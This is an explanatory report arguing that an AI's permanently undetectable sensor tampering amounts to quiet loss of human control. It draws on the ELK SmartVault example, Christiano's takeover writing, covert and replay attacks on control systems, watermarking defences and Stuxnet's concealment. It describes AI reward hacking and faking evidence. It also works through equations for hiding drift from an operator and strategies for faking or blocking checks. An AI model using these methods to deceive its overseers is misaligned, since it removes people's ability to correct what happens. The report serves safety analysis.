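# Why permanently undetectable tampering implies loss of control over the real world

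## The question and the argument in outline

Sensor tampering means making measurements show a good result whatever is really happening. Sensors here include cameras, audits, written reports, stored data and anything else through which people learn how a job is going. AI safety researchers worry about tampering because people judge AI systems largely by these measurements, and a system that can do a hard job may also be able to fake the evidence that it did. The damage is plain if somebody catches the fake, but it is harder to say what people lose if nobody ever does. One answer is that they lose little, and another is that they lose control over some part of the world, because an AI can keep a falsehood hidden forever only if it has already taken that control from them.

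### The SmartVault

The standard example is a diamond in a vault. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the AI safety research group Alignment Research Center, describes an imaginary security system called the SmartVault. It is a building full of sensors and actuators (devices that move or switch things). The owner can watch the diamond through a camera but does not know how to operate all the actuators to stop a clever thief, so he builds an AI to do it.

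The AI plans using a trained model, the predictor, which takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera would show if the AI carried out that sequence. People judge how good predicted footage looks, and a second model learns to copy their judgments. The AI then searches through a great many action sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage scores well.

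Some sequences are simple enough for a person to follow, but many are not, which is why the owner wanted an AI. A person can judge those only by the predicted footage. One of them might let the thief take the diamond and leave a convincing fake on the pedestal, or feed the camera a false picture. The predicted footage would still show a diamond on the pedestal, so the sequence would score very well.

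It helps to write down the two quantities that have come apart:

- what the AI maximises: P(the camera shows a diamond, given the plan)
- what the owner wants: P(the diamond is in the vault, given the plan)

While the camera works normally, these are the same number. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the best honest defence keeps the diamond safe 95% of the time, so it gets 0.95 on both lines. A plan that slides a picture in front of the lens gets 0.999 on the first line and perhaps 0.10 on the second. The search selects for good footage, so it compares 0.999 with 0.95 and chooses the plan with the picture, even if the AI doesn't dislike its owner.

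The faking plan does not always win. If the lens were very hard to reach, that plan might score 0.60 and lose. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, the danger arises when tampering with the sensors is easier than achieving the goal. That condition probably holds more often as the job gets harder, since better thieves lower the honest plan's score of 0.95 but not the faked picture's 0.999. A wider search also makes the AI more likely to find a faking plan.

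The same thing can happen during training, before any AI plans anything. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an explanation for general readers, describes a simulated thief who tapes a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens. The human rater sees a diamond and presses the reward lever, which nudges the AI towards helping thieves do this. Even an AI far cleverer than the thief may learn to help him, because training selects for reward and the AI gets more of it by cooperating with him than by stopping him.

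Once the picture is in place, the footage no longer depends on the diamond. *Is ELK enough?*, an essay on the same problem, describes a family of plans for "going into the matrix", in which anything may happen after the tampering as long as nothing later undoes the tampering. The footage is identical whether the thief sells the diamond or changes his mind and puts it back, so the AI has no reason to prefer a plan in which he puts it back.

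The obvious remedy is to add more cameras, perhaps ones that watch one another. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't rely on it. They argue that its success against a sufficiently sophisticated plan depends on luck and circumstance, and that it commits people to installing ever more sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system. They would rather get the AI to report what it knows, since a predictor that correctly predicts the faked footage must somehow represent the faking. They call this problem eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), and "Finding the tampering while it can still be found" covers the methods.

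### If nobody ever finds out

Suppose the faking plan keeps working. Every morning until he dies at ninety, the owner sees the diamond on his screen and is pleased. What has he lost?

The doubt is serious because the owner never meant to sell the diamond. All he ever got from it was the sight of it on a screen, and he had that to the end. The same doubt arises if an AI shows people a flourishing world for as long as they live and nothing they do or see ever contradicts it, because they then have every experience that a flourishing world would have given them.

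The argument examined here is about what the AI would have to do, year after year, to make certain that the owner never discovered the deception. It does not depend on the owner caring about the diamond itself. One could also reply that people care about diamonds and not pictures of diamonds, and that a deceived man is badly off whether or not he knows it. Many philosophers would agree.

1. The falsified fact has consequences that people could run into.
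2. Hiding the fact forever means that no probe reveals it. A probe is any human action whose observed result would differ if the falsified fact came to light, such as an inspection, an experiment or a withdrawal of money.
3. This requires power over the results of probes, or over whether people make them.
4. Whoever has that power decides what happens in the affected part of the world.
5. So people have lost control there, though they feel nothing.

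In the vault example, if the diamond is gone, a buyer's gemmologist would reject a fake, an insurer's inspector might, and the real stone could turn up at an auction. The owner could arrange such a check at any time in his life, and his heirs could do so after his death. A picture in front of the camera wouldn't fool these checks, so the AI must do more. It can make each check give the right result, by planting a fake good enough to fool the gemmologist or by altering the gemmologist's report. Or it can prevent every check, for example by jamming the door, getting the appointment cancelled, or somehow making the owner lose interest in selling.

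Suppose the owner does decide to sell. Whether the sale goes ahead, what the buyer takes home, and what they both believe about it afterwards all depend on the AI. The owner still gives orders, but they no longer determine the outcome. In this report, loss of control means that people's choices no longer determine, or can no longer correct, what happens in the actual world. The owner has lost control in this sense without knowing it. His case is an example of quiet disempowerment, which is loss of control that the people concerned do not notice because their experience is unchanged.

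Put this way the argument can look like a proof. It isn't one yet, and the steps are not equally secure.

Steps 1 to 3 are tested in "Why the falsehood must be defended against every later check". Some facts may have no consequences that anyone could ever encounter, and step 1 would be false of those facts. The limiting case is also awkward, because the better the fake stone does on every test that anyone could run, the harder it is to say in what way it is fake.

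The argument depends most on step 4, which raises two separate issues. "How false readings take control from an operator" covers the mechanism in its simplest form, with one operator and one machine, and then feedback, the loop in which people observe the state of the world, act on it and observe the result. "How much of the world the loss of control covers" is about how far "the affected part of the world" extends, which matters because the conclusion would be true but rather limited if that part were only one vault.

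"Whether people have lost control if their lives feel the same" examines step 5 and returns to the doubt about the contented owner.

The five steps don't explain why an AI would permanently hide its tampering when it could simply guard the diamond. "Why punishing discovered deception can favour permanent deception" discusses the incentives.

### Undetected and undetectable

Everything above depends on the distinction between undetected and undetectable tampering. Tampering is undetected if no probe that people actually make ever reveals it, and undetectable if no probe that they could make would reveal it.

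Let Q be the set of probes people could make and M the smaller set they do make. For each probe q, we compare the result people get with the result they would get if the false claim were true.

- Undetected: the two results match for every q in M.
- Undetectable: the two results match for every q in Q.

Since M is part of Q, undetectable tampering is always undetected, but undetected tampering is not always undetectable. For example, a photograph might hang in front of the lens in the vault, the owner might never open the door, and a flood might bury the building after his death. Nobody would ever find out, yet on any afternoon in those forty years he could have walked in and seen an empty pedestal. The AI (or the thief, or the tape) had no power over him, and the tampering went undetected only because he happened never to look.

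Tampering that can't be detected has to go much further. *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, a post by Paul Christiano for the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI that has secretly built an army of tiny machines. They take apart the objects in a room and replace them with fakes that look the same from outside. If someone breaks an egg to check, the machines produce the sound of the crack and make a yolk on demand. Almost any experiment gives the expected result. The falsehood no longer depends on luck, because the person in the room could try any test they thought of and still learn nothing.

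The argument is about the second kind of case only. The fact that nobody ever discovered a deception doesn't show who was in control. Without the distinction between the two kinds of case, we would have to credit enormous power to every forger who died before experts examined the work. The doubt about the contented owner is appealing partly because of the same confusion. People picture the case of the photograph and the flood, where very little has happened to the owner beyond the theft, and then apply the same judgment to the case of the tiny machines.

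The meaning of "could" also depends on who is investigating, with which instruments, and over what period. A laboratory may detect a fake that a jeweller with a magnifying glass misses, and a laboratory in the next century may detect one that today's laboratories miss. The argument concerns tampering that stays hidden forever, so Q has to include probes that nobody has thought of yet. This makes the premise very demanding, but it also makes the conclusion easier to reach, because an AI that is ready for every probe of every future generation is plainly not a minor presence in the world. In the same Alignment Research Center post, Christiano claims only that such failures are possible and leaves aside how probable they are.

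### Where the argument comes from

No single text appears to set out the whole argument. The numbered version above is a reconstruction from the ELK report and Christiano's later writing and talks.

Steps 2 and 3 are based on a passage in one of the report's appendices. Christiano and colleagues suppose that a powerful AI is running things and that the people on camera look safe and happy, and they ask why. The ordinary explanation is that the AI kept them safe, they went on living, and the cameras recorded it. Other explanations would produce the same footage. The data may not come from the camera, or the camera may point at a moving picture. The people may be automata, actors trained to seem happy, or the original people with tiny computers operating some of their neurons. In all of these cases the scene can still look normal, but "only because someone somewhere did additional work".

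The argument rests on what happens by default. A living person looks much the same from one day to the next without anyone arranging it. A video could show nearly anything, so if it shows that person going about her usual business, someone deliberately made it look that way. Likewise, if someone swaps your chair at 7:05 for a new one that looks identical, the chair you see a minute later looks right because someone chose the replacement to match, and it would be wrong to say that nothing has happened to the chair. The Alignment Research Center's post on distinguishing mechanisms draws the same contrast for sensor readings, which are normally consistent because the world is, while a fiction is consistent because someone designed it to be.

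This is good support for the claim that a convincing falsehood takes effort, but it is not enough to establish that a permanent one takes control over the real world. The man who swapped the chair did his additional work only once, in under a minute. The argument must add that the work never ends, because people can always make another probe, and that it extends to whatever they try.

Christiano comes closer to this when he considers whether people could expose tampering by experiment. In the post with the tiny machines, he gives two ways every such experiment might fail. The sensors that record its results may also be compromised, with no sequence of actions that would repair them. Alternatively, the actuators may be compromised, so that the experiment people set out to perform is not the one that happens, or the experimenter is in no state to perform it. Step 3 essentially consists of these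 two possibilities, power over the results of probes and power over whether people make them.

Christiano and colleagues make the link to disempowerment in a single sentence, where they say that every counterexample to ELK traces back to a situation in which a powerful AI "deliberately and irreversibly disempowers humanity". They use "counterexample" to mean an imagined case in which some training method produces an AI that gives a plainly false answer while knowing better. Read literally, the claim is puzzling, because stealing a diamond disempowers nobody, so the vault evidently stands for something larger. They make the claim while defending their research method, to show that their toy problems stay close to the real danger, and they do not derive it. Steps 3 to 5 try to supply that derivation.

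Another passage resembles that derivation but runs in the wrong direction. According to the Alignment Research Center's post on mechanisms, if a "sensor reading" is just whatever ends up in a dataset in some data centre, then any successful robot rebellion would amount to undetectable tampering, because the victors could erase whatever evidence the sensors had recorded. That seems right, but it shows that control of the world is enough for undetectable tampering. The argument needs the converse, that undetectable tampering is enough to show control, and this has to be argued for separately.

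The talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023) comes closest to giving the full chain of argument. It describes a range of ways an AI might corrupt the measurements people use to reward it. At the mild end, the AI flatters its evaluators. Further along, it writes code that fools their tests, then false logs that hide its errors, then it compromises a server so that later investigators find nothing odd. At the far end, all the AI systems together disempower humanity, after which it no longer matters whether people would like to go back and change the record. Christiano says that if the AI cares only about never doing what people will eventually mark down, and people would eventually catch such failures, then all of these are errors except the last. A similar pressure is central to a failure story he wrote in 2021.

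The talk therefore includes permanence and the idea that only very great power secures it, but it differs from the numbered argument in two ways. First, Christiano is reasoning about which kinds of misbehaviour would benefit an AI, and does not try to show that keeping a single falsehood hidden forever would by itself amount to taking control. Second, in his last case, people whom AI systems have disempowered may know it and be unable to do anything about it, which protects the AI's reward just as effectively as ignorance would. The claim that people could lose control of the world without noticing belongs to the reconstruction and needs its own argument.

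## How false readings take control from an operator

Step 4 of the argument is that whoever has power over people's checks decides what happens in the affected part of the world. This is easiest to examine with one operator and one machine, a case where control engineers have worked out fairly exactly how much control an operator loses to false readings. He usually loses only part of it to false readings alone, and loses the rest when the attacker also has access to the machine's inputs.

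### Control as feedback

In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd divide the feedback loop into estimation (the operator reads his instruments), decision, and actuation (he acts on the machine). Control that uses the readings is called closed-loop. The operator can also skip estimation, which is called open-loop control. Their examples of this are a throttle and a hand brake, which do the same thing whatever the car is doing.

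A heater on a timer is open-loop, and a heater with a thermostat is closed-loop. The timer works well enough on an ordinary day, but if someone leaves a window open, only the thermostat can compensate. If its thermometer is stuck at 20 degrees, the thermostat can't respond either, so the household is back to open-loop control without knowing it.

The cost of the stuck thermometer therefore depends on how well the household could have managed without looking.

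### The Touchette–Lloyd bound

An earlier paper, Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), turns this into a formula. It measures uncertainty about the machine's state X by its entropy, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), in bits. A state that is equally likely to be either of two things has an entropy of one bit, and a state that the operator can predict with certainty has none. Good control lowers the entropy, because the operator wants the machine to end up in the same place wherever it started. The bound is

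ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C)

where

- ΔH(closed) is the uncertainty that a controller removes when it uses readings
- ΔH(open) is the most that a controller could remove by acting without looking
- I(X;C) is the mutual information between the state X and the controller's action C, or how many bits the action carries about the state.

The reasoning behind it is short. A controller with readings works like a collection of blind controllers, one for each possible reading. The reading first narrows down the states the machine might be in, which removes I(X;C) bits on average. The operator then applies some action to the states that remain, and this can't remove more than the best blind action would. Adding the two amounts gives the bound. (In their longer paper, Touchette and Lloyd take ΔH(open) over every possible starting distribution, because a reading may leave the operator with a set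 of states on which some blind action works unusually well.)

An operator's actions can carry information about the state only if that information reached him. If his readings don't depend on the state and he has no other source of information about it, then I(X;C), the information his actions carry about the state, is zero. He is left with ΔH(open), the entropy reduction he can achieve without feedback.

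### A switch with two buttons

Touchette and Lloyd illustrate the bound with a single bit. Suppose a switch is equally likely to be at 0 or at 1, and the operator wants it at 0. He has two buttons, "leave" and "flip". If he can't see the switch, neither helps, because either button leaves it equally likely to be at 0 or 1. So ΔH(open) is zero, and any control he has over the switch depends on the reading.

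| Reading | Information available | Best policy | Chance of ending at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1 bit | flip if it shows 1 | 100% |
| Wrong 10% of the time | 0.53 bits | flip if it shows 1 | 90% |
| Always shows 0 | 0 bits | none is better than another | 50% |
| Always inverted | 1 bit | flip if it shows 0 | 100% |

With a true reading, the operator is right every time. When the reading always shows 0, he always leaves the switch alone and is right only half the time. Flipping it every time or tossing a coin would work no better.

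An operator who knows that a reading is inverted loses no control, even though the reading is wrong every time. An operator who trusts it will always set the switch to 1, and the bound treats this as perfect control because entropy measures how predictable the final state is, not whether anyone wanted it. Touchette and Lloyd call the ability to limit entropy a prerequisite of control, not the whole of it. (According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to more general cost functions, which can take account of what the operator wants.) A reading that is wrong in a regular way still depends on the state, so people can learn to correct for it. The picture in front of the vault's camera is like the constant reading, which people can't correct because it stays the same whatever the state is.

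A third button, "reset", would put the switch at 0 wherever it was before. It would remove one bit of uncertainty without any reading, so ΔH(open) would rise from zero to one and the false reading would no longer reduce the operator's control. "Reset" can do this because it merges the possible states into one, while "leave" and "flip" only rearrange them.

The operator does have to press the reset button, though. If the display always shows 0, he has no apparent reason to, and real resets tend to be expensive (shutting down a plant loses production). So the false reading may still lead him not to use the control he has.

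In systems at the other extreme, every available action adds uncertainty. Touchette and Lloyd simulate one, a chaotic equation whose value jumps erratically between 0 and 1. Their controller reads each value and slightly adjusts a parameter whenever the value comes near a target of about 0.74. They switch it on at step 50, and it holds the value there until they switch it off at step 150, when the erratic motion immediately returns. To hold such a system, a controller needs a minimum number of bits of information about it at every step. False readings would leave the operator with no control over it and no way to reset it blind.

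False readings alone remove only the control that depends on observing the machine. An operator may lose all control of a machine that needs constant steering, but may lose none if the machine has a good reset button. This leaves a gap in step 4, which closes only if the attacker can also tamper with the buttons.

### Covert attacks

In control engineering, a covert attack changes what a plant does and falsifies its readings so that the operator sees normal operation. Roy Smith described such attacks in 2011 and in later papers.

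A tank of liquid is enough to show how they work. Let x(t) be the number of degrees by which the tank is warmer than the room at minute t. Each minute it keeps 90% of that excess, and the operator's heater adds u(t) degrees. The attacker has access to the heater too and adds a(t):

x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t) + a(t)

With u = 5 and no attack the tank settles at 50, since it then loses 5 degrees a minute and gains 5. If the attacker adds a steady a = 1, it drifts up to 60. An honest thermometer would show this, so the attacker keeps a running account of the damage:

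e(t+1) = 0.9e(t) + a(t), starting at e(0) = 0

and reports x(t) − e(t) in place of x(t). Subtracting the second equation from the first shows what the operator sees. Writing r(t) for the reported value,

r(t+1) = 0.9r(t) + u(t)

This is the same equation as for a tank that nobody is attacking. The attacker's input no longer appears in it, so the reading stays at 50 while the tank climbs to 60. The equation also doesn't limit the size of the attack. With a = 10, the tank would drift by 100 degrees and the reading would still be 50. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025), a review of the field, states more generally that a covert attacker with perfect knowledge of the system can do unbounded damage.

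The attacker's correction cancels the drift only if he knows exactly how the tank behaves. Suppose he wrongly believes that the tank keeps 80% of its heat each minute and uses 0.8 to calculate the correction. The correction then levels off at 5 when the true drift is 10, so the reading ends up wrong by 5.

| Minute | True drift | Error in the reading, correct model (0.9) | Error in the reading, wrong model (0.8) |
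|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 4.10 | 0 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 6.51 | 0 | 2.05 |
| 20 | 8.78 | 0 | 3.84 |
| 40 | 9.85 | 0 | 4.85 |

The mistake hardly shows at first, but by minute 20 the operator sees a tank nearly 4 degrees warmer than his heater setting can explain. He may turn the heater down until the display shows 50 again. The true temperature is then 55, and the heater is adding 4.5 degrees of heat a minute, although he has always needed 5 to hold the display at 50. Whether or not he adjusts the heater, an attentive operator has a clue that something is wrong.

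So far the operator's own commands still reach the tank. If he turned the heater off, the tank would cool, though not to where he thought. But an attacker who can see u(t) can choose a(t) = −u(t) + v(t), where v(t) is whatever heating the attacker prefers. The tank then follows

x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + v(t)

and the operator's input has vanished from it. The reported value still follows r(t+1) = 0.9r(t) + u(t). If he raises the heater from 5 to 6, his display climbs smoothly from 50 to 60, just as it should, while the tank stays at 50 because the attacker has left v at 5. He can test the heater as often as he likes and it will always appear to work. The reset button has gone the same way as the others, since pressing it changes only the display.

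The operator with false readings and a working heater still affects the tank, unlike the operator whose commands the attacker cancels. But he can no longer correct what happens to it, because his commands don't depend on its actual temperature.

### Replaying old readings

A simpler attack is to record the readings on a quiet day and play them back. According to *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026), replay attacks are simple and stealthy and need no model of the plant. The attacker doesn't have to know whether the tank keeps 90% of its heat or 80%, because the recording came from the real tank.

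A recording doesn't respond to what the operator does. If he raises the heater from 5 to 6 during a replay, the display stays at 50, and he knows that something is wrong. A replay can therefore fool him only while he watches without changing anything. The covert attack can also fool him when he tests the system from the control room, at least if he uses only the heater and thermometer that the attacker has compromised. Neither attack can fool someone who checks the tank by hand.

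### What a covert attacker needs

*Deep Learning based Covert Attack Identification for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) states that the attacker needs access to the control actions and sensor readings, as well as knowledge of the plant. It also extends the attack to nonlinear plants, where simple subtraction no longer works. In these plants, the attacker reads the operator's command, simulates the sensor reading it should produce, and replaces the real reading with the simulated one.

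Learning how the plant behaves is probably the hardest part for an outsider. *Covert Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (2016) warns that without an accurate model the consequences of the attack may be unpredictable, and it describes a preliminary attack used only to learn how the plant and its controller behave. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) models fluoride dosing from records taken every 15 minutes at a real plant in Peninsular Malaysia, and uses a scaling factor to represent the simulated attacker's error about the plant. If the attacker in the tank example always underestimates the drift by 5%, the display is wrong by 5% of the true drift. An alarm set at half a degree then won't sound until the tank is 10 degrees off. With a 20% underestimate, it sounds at 2.5 degrees, so a worse model leaves less room for hidden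 damage but still leaves some.

An attacker with a perfect model of the system must still prepare before he can launch the worst attack. *Experimental evaluation of sensor attacks and defense mechanisms in feedback systems* (2021) considers an attacker who knows the whole system and can change its sensor readings. To avoid setting off the alarm, he must also know the current internal state of the controller and of the alarm system. His preparation takes two stages, with the worst attack as the third, and the paper tests this strategy on a real process. The tank example avoids the need for preparation by starting e at exactly 0.

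A human attacker has to break in to get any of these things, but the AI in the SmartVault has most of them by design. It controls the actuators, has access to the footage, and has a model in its predictor. A predictor good enough to defend the diamond may well be good enough for a covert attack on the owner.

### Secret test signals

Operators can catch a replay by constantly changing something and checking whether the readings respond, because replayed readings can't. Engineers call this dynamic watermarking. *A Dynamic Watermarking Technique for Matching Communication Addresses with Cars* (2025) explains it using an equation just like the tank's. The device that drives the actuator adds a small random signal to each command and keeps the values secret. Two statistical tests then check whether the reported output contains that signal's effect.

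Suppose the heater adds or removes an extra degree each minute according to a secret coin toss. Anyone who knows the tank's equation can use one reading to predict the next under ordinary heating, then recover the toss from the difference between the prediction and the actual reading. In a replay, the recovered tosses are those made on the day of the recording, and they match today's only about half the time. The chance that twenty in a row match by luck is less than one in a million. Real sensors are noisy, so the test takes longer, but it works the same way.

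Recent papers mostly extend the idea to harder systems. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* deals with nonlinear plants, and *DynaMark* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to set the signals in machine-tool controllers. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) uses one mathematical framework for both watermarks and defences that keep changing the control system itself. Its detector computes a quantity that is zero in normal operation and nonzero during a replay.

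*Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026) is closest to the vault, because its sensor is a camera. A neural network steers a machine using the camera's images, and an attacker may replace the live images with old ones. The system adds a secret disturbance to the machine's movements, checks whether the images respond to it, and accumulates evidence of an attack over time. When the evidence passes a threshold, a supervisor hands the machine to a second controller that brings it to a stop without using the images. This handover is the reset button from the switch example, triggered here by a test. The disturbance makes the machine steer slightly worse all the time, so its designers have to choose it carefully.

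Secret signals in the input are much less effective against a covert attack. In the tank, an attacker who subtracts e(t) from the true reading removes only his own contribution. The coin tosses still affect the real temperature, so they remain in the altered reading and the test passes. The test would catch an attacker who replaces the reading with a simulation, provided he can't see the tosses, and it might help against an attacker with a poor model of the tank.

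The review of networked control systems describes a defence in which the sensor scrambles its reading before sending it and the control room unscrambles it. If the sensor simply doubled the reading, a true temperature of 60 would go out as 120. An attacker who doesn't know this subtracts his usual 10 and passes on 110. The control room halves that and gets 55 instead of the 50 it expected. Doubling would be easy to guess, so the actual scheme uses a more complicated transformation, but an attacker who learned it could scale his correction to match and go undetected again.

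Each of these defences relies on a component that the attacker can neither read nor alter, such as the device that tosses the coin or the sensor that does the scrambling. They don't help once the attacker controls that component.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, malicious software that attacked the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, is the best-documented case of an attacker falsifying an operator's readings while damaging the operator's machines. No government has taken responsibility for it, as ABC News' *Cyber Superweapon Stuxnet Even Older Than Thought* (2013) notes, though the New York Times attributed it to the United States and Israel.

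Natanz enriches uranium by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in thousands of centrifuges, grouped into cascades of 164. The centrifuges are IR-1s, an old and fragile design. Stuxnet attacked them in two quite different ways.

The first version of Stuxnet attacked the valves. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues at the security company Symantec, reconstructs the attack from the code. The program waited for weeks until the plant was running steadily, then took 21 snapshots of the readings, one second apart. It played these 21 seconds back in a loop while it closed the valves on most of the centrifuges, so that gas continued to flow in but could not get out. The code checked whether the pressure had reached five times its normal level. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), by the German control-systems specialist Langner, adds that the plant's own control program kept running during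 the attack. It received the looped readings and issued commands, but these no longer had any effect on the equipment. In the last stage of each attack, for almost seven minutes, the code blocked all attempts to change a device's settings.

So the operators lost their readings and their controls together, as in the second half of the tank example. But the readings were only a replay and could not have responded if someone had tried to change the pressure. This is presumably one reason why the program waited until the plant was steady, when nobody was likely to try to change anything.

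The second version, from 2009 and 2010, attacked the motors. According to Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, the program observed for about 13 days, then ordered the centrifuges up to 1,410 Hz (84,600 revolutions a minute) for 15 minutes. The normal speed is about 63,000 revolutions a minute. After about 27 more days, it ordered them down to 2 Hz, almost a standstill, and back up again, which took 50 minutes. The cycle then repeated. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, say that 1,410 Hz is about as fast as the aluminium rotor can spin without flying apart. They also doubt that the motors had time to reach either speed before the attack ended.

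Sources disagree about what the operators saw during these attacks. According to Symantec, the program recorded normal speeds and played them back to the monitoring software. Langner calls this a common misconception and says that only the valve attack used a replay. In the motor attack, he says, the program suspended the plant's control code, so the stored speeds stopped updating and any display froze at its last normal value. Either would have looked normal to an operator, because a centrifuge is supposed to spin at a constant speed. The frozen display is like the switch whose reading always shows 0, and producing it required no model.

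Stuxnet also protected its code from engineers who inspected the controllers. Symantec found that if they asked for a list of the code on an infected controller, Stuxnet left out the malicious blocks, and if they asked to read a block it had altered, it returned a clean copy. When they tried to overwrite an altered block, Stuxnet infected the new version as they wrote it to the controller.

The physical damage from Stuxnet is uncertain. Albright and colleagues found that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, when it had at most 8,692 installed. But the IR-1 centrifuge breaks so often that officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency put its normal failure rate at up to 10% a year, which would be several hundred centrifuges. Albright and colleagues consider Stuxnet a reasonable explanation for the excess, but they could not rule out faulty manufacturing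 or confirm that the plant used the motor drives that Stuxnet targets. Production of enriched uranium rose over the same months. Langner thinks the attackers meant to wear the rotors out early and baffle the engineers, not cause a catastrophe, and that a plant where centrifuges broke every week suited this aim.

Stuxnet never had full control of the plant. Langner notes that the motor attack left the cascade protection system running, which could isolate broken centrifuges and dump the gas. Symantec told Albright and colleagues that it had found no code to block the dumping. The plant may therefore have had a working reset. Its staff also had sources of information outside the falsified loop. Langner remarks that any experienced worker who took off his ear protection could have heard 164 centrifuges slow down from 63,000 revolutions a minute and start up again.

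The attackers did not have full control either. Langner says they had no way to call off the program once it was on a controller, and in August 2010 Iran's telecommunications provider cut the program's link to its makers' servers, after which it ran on its own. During an attack, neither the operators nor the program's makers could steer the centrifuges. The claim in step 4 that whoever has power over the checks decides what happens is therefore slightly too strong, because people can lose control of a machine without anyone else being able to direct it.

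The first version was in circulation by November 2007, when somebody submitted a copy to a public virus-scanning service, but nobody understood what it was. The second version spread far more aggressively, and in 2010 VirusBlokAda, a small antivirus company in Belarus, found it. The journalist Zetter (2011) traces the discovery to a customer's computer in Iran that kept restarting itself. The second version still contained disused parts of the valve attack, which led researchers back to the first. Without that clue, according to The Langner Group's *Langner's final Stuxnet analysis comes with surprises* (2013), nobody would have discovered the valve attack.

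## Why the falsehood must be defended against every later check

Stuxnet stayed hidden for years, until a computer in Iran that kept restarting led to its discovery. To stay hidden forever, a falsehood must survive every accident of this kind. Because people can always check again, steps 1 to 3 of the argument conclude that only someone with the power to fake or block their checks can keep the secret. This seems right for facts that continue to have consequences, but a secret can also last without anyone having power over others.

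### The arithmetic of permanence

The detection hazard is the chance that people discover the tampering in a given period, if they have not discovered it before. Call it h₁ in the first year, h₂ in the second, and so on. The tampering survives n years with probability

(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ)

and the chance that nobody ever discovers it is the value this product approaches as n grows.

If a deception has a constant 1% chance of being discovered each year, it has a 37% chance of lasting 100 years, a 0.7% chance of lasting 500, and no chance of lasting forever. A more careful deceiver who cuts the yearly risk to 0.01% has a 37% chance of keeping the deception going for 10,000 years, but the chance of it lasting forever is still zero.

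The product stays above zero only if the hazards add up to a finite sum. Since 1 − h is never more than e^(−h), the product is never more than e^(−(h₁ + h₂ + …)), which is zero if the sum is infinite. The converse also holds, as long as discovery is not certain in any single year. If the sum is finite, the hazards after some year add up to less than a half. The chance of discovery after that year can't exceed their sum, so a deception that survives that year will probably last forever.

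Suppose the hazard starts at 1% and halves every year. The hazards then add up to 2%, and about 98% of such deceptions survive forever. A slower fall isn't enough:

| Hazard | Survive 100 years | Survive 500 years | Survive forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 37% | 0.7% | 0% |
| 1% divided by the number of the year (1%, 0.5%, 0.33% …) | 95% | 93% | 0% |
| 1%, halving every year | 98% | 98% | 98% |

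If the hazard in each year is 1% divided by the number of that year, the deception is certain to fail eventually, but it takes roughly 10³⁰ years before half of such deceptions have failed. That is too long to matter to any real deceiver, so the argument doesn't require a deception that lasts forever in the mathematical sense. It is more useful to limit the total hazard over a given period. An AI that wants a 99% chance of staying hidden must keep that total to about 0.01, which allows a hazard of one in 10,000 each year for a century, or one in a million each year for ten thousand years.

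This budget has to cover everybody. If eight billion people each had the same independent chance of discovering the truth, a total hazard of one in a million a year would allow each person a chance of about one in eight million billion a year. A small secret has far fewer possible checkers, because most people will never go near any particular vault, but a falsehood about the state of the whole world may have close to eight billion.

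### Four ways the hazard can fall

At least four things could bring the hazard down this far:

- (a) People stop checking.
- (b) The evidence perishes.
- (c) The deceiver fakes the result of each check.
- (d) The deceiver prevents the checks.

Only (c) and (d) give the deceiver power over people. If (a) or (b) alone can hide a falsehood forever, then a permanent falsehood doesn't prove that anyone has lost control.

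The photograph that hung in the vault until a flood buried the building is a case of (a), at least while the owner was alive. The argument doesn't cover this case, because the falsehood was undetected but not undetectable. A deceiver who wants to be sure of success also can't rely on (a), because other people decide whether to look. If he makes them lose interest, he is preventing the checks, which is (d).

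The same reply works less well for (b). Suppose the false claim is that a guard stayed awake on the night of 3 March. The vault's recorder overwrites its footage after ninety days, and the guard dies some years later. After that, perhaps no test anyone could run would show whether he slept. The falsehood would then be undetectable, even though nobody has power over anybody else.

A good defence of the argument shouldn't depend on how long a recorder keeps its footage. In the guard's case, one could answer that people had ninety days to watch the footage, so over its whole history the falsehood was only undetected rather than undetectable. That answer wouldn't work if the evidence had vanished at once.

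A better answer distinguishes past events from lasting states. Evidence of what the guard did on 3 March can only shrink, because the event is over. But an empty pedestal is still empty tomorrow, so the next visitor can see that the diamond is gone even if all earlier evidence has been lost. People mostly base their decisions on lasting states, such as whether the diamond is there or the water is clean. Step 1 must therefore be restricted to falsified facts that go on having consequences. The section "How much of the world the loss of control covers" discusses which facts do.

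Long survival is therefore weak evidence of control. Suppose there are 1,000 deceptions, of which 500 concern lasting states and each have a 1% chance of being exposed each year, while the evidence against the other 500 has perished. After 500 years, about three of the first 500 would still be hidden, along with all of the others, so almost all the surviving deceptions would be hidden because no evidence is left to find.

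### Preparing only for the expected checks

An AI could save most of the work by predicting which checks people will make and preparing only for those. If its predictions were perfect, nobody would ever discover the tampering, and the AI would not have needed any power over the other checks.

By definition, this tampering is undetected but not undetectable, so it is not a counterexample to step 3. People could still discover it, though they happen never to do so. But the plan is fragile because the AI has to predict every inspector's choices for as long as the secret must last, and its mistakes count against the same small budget.

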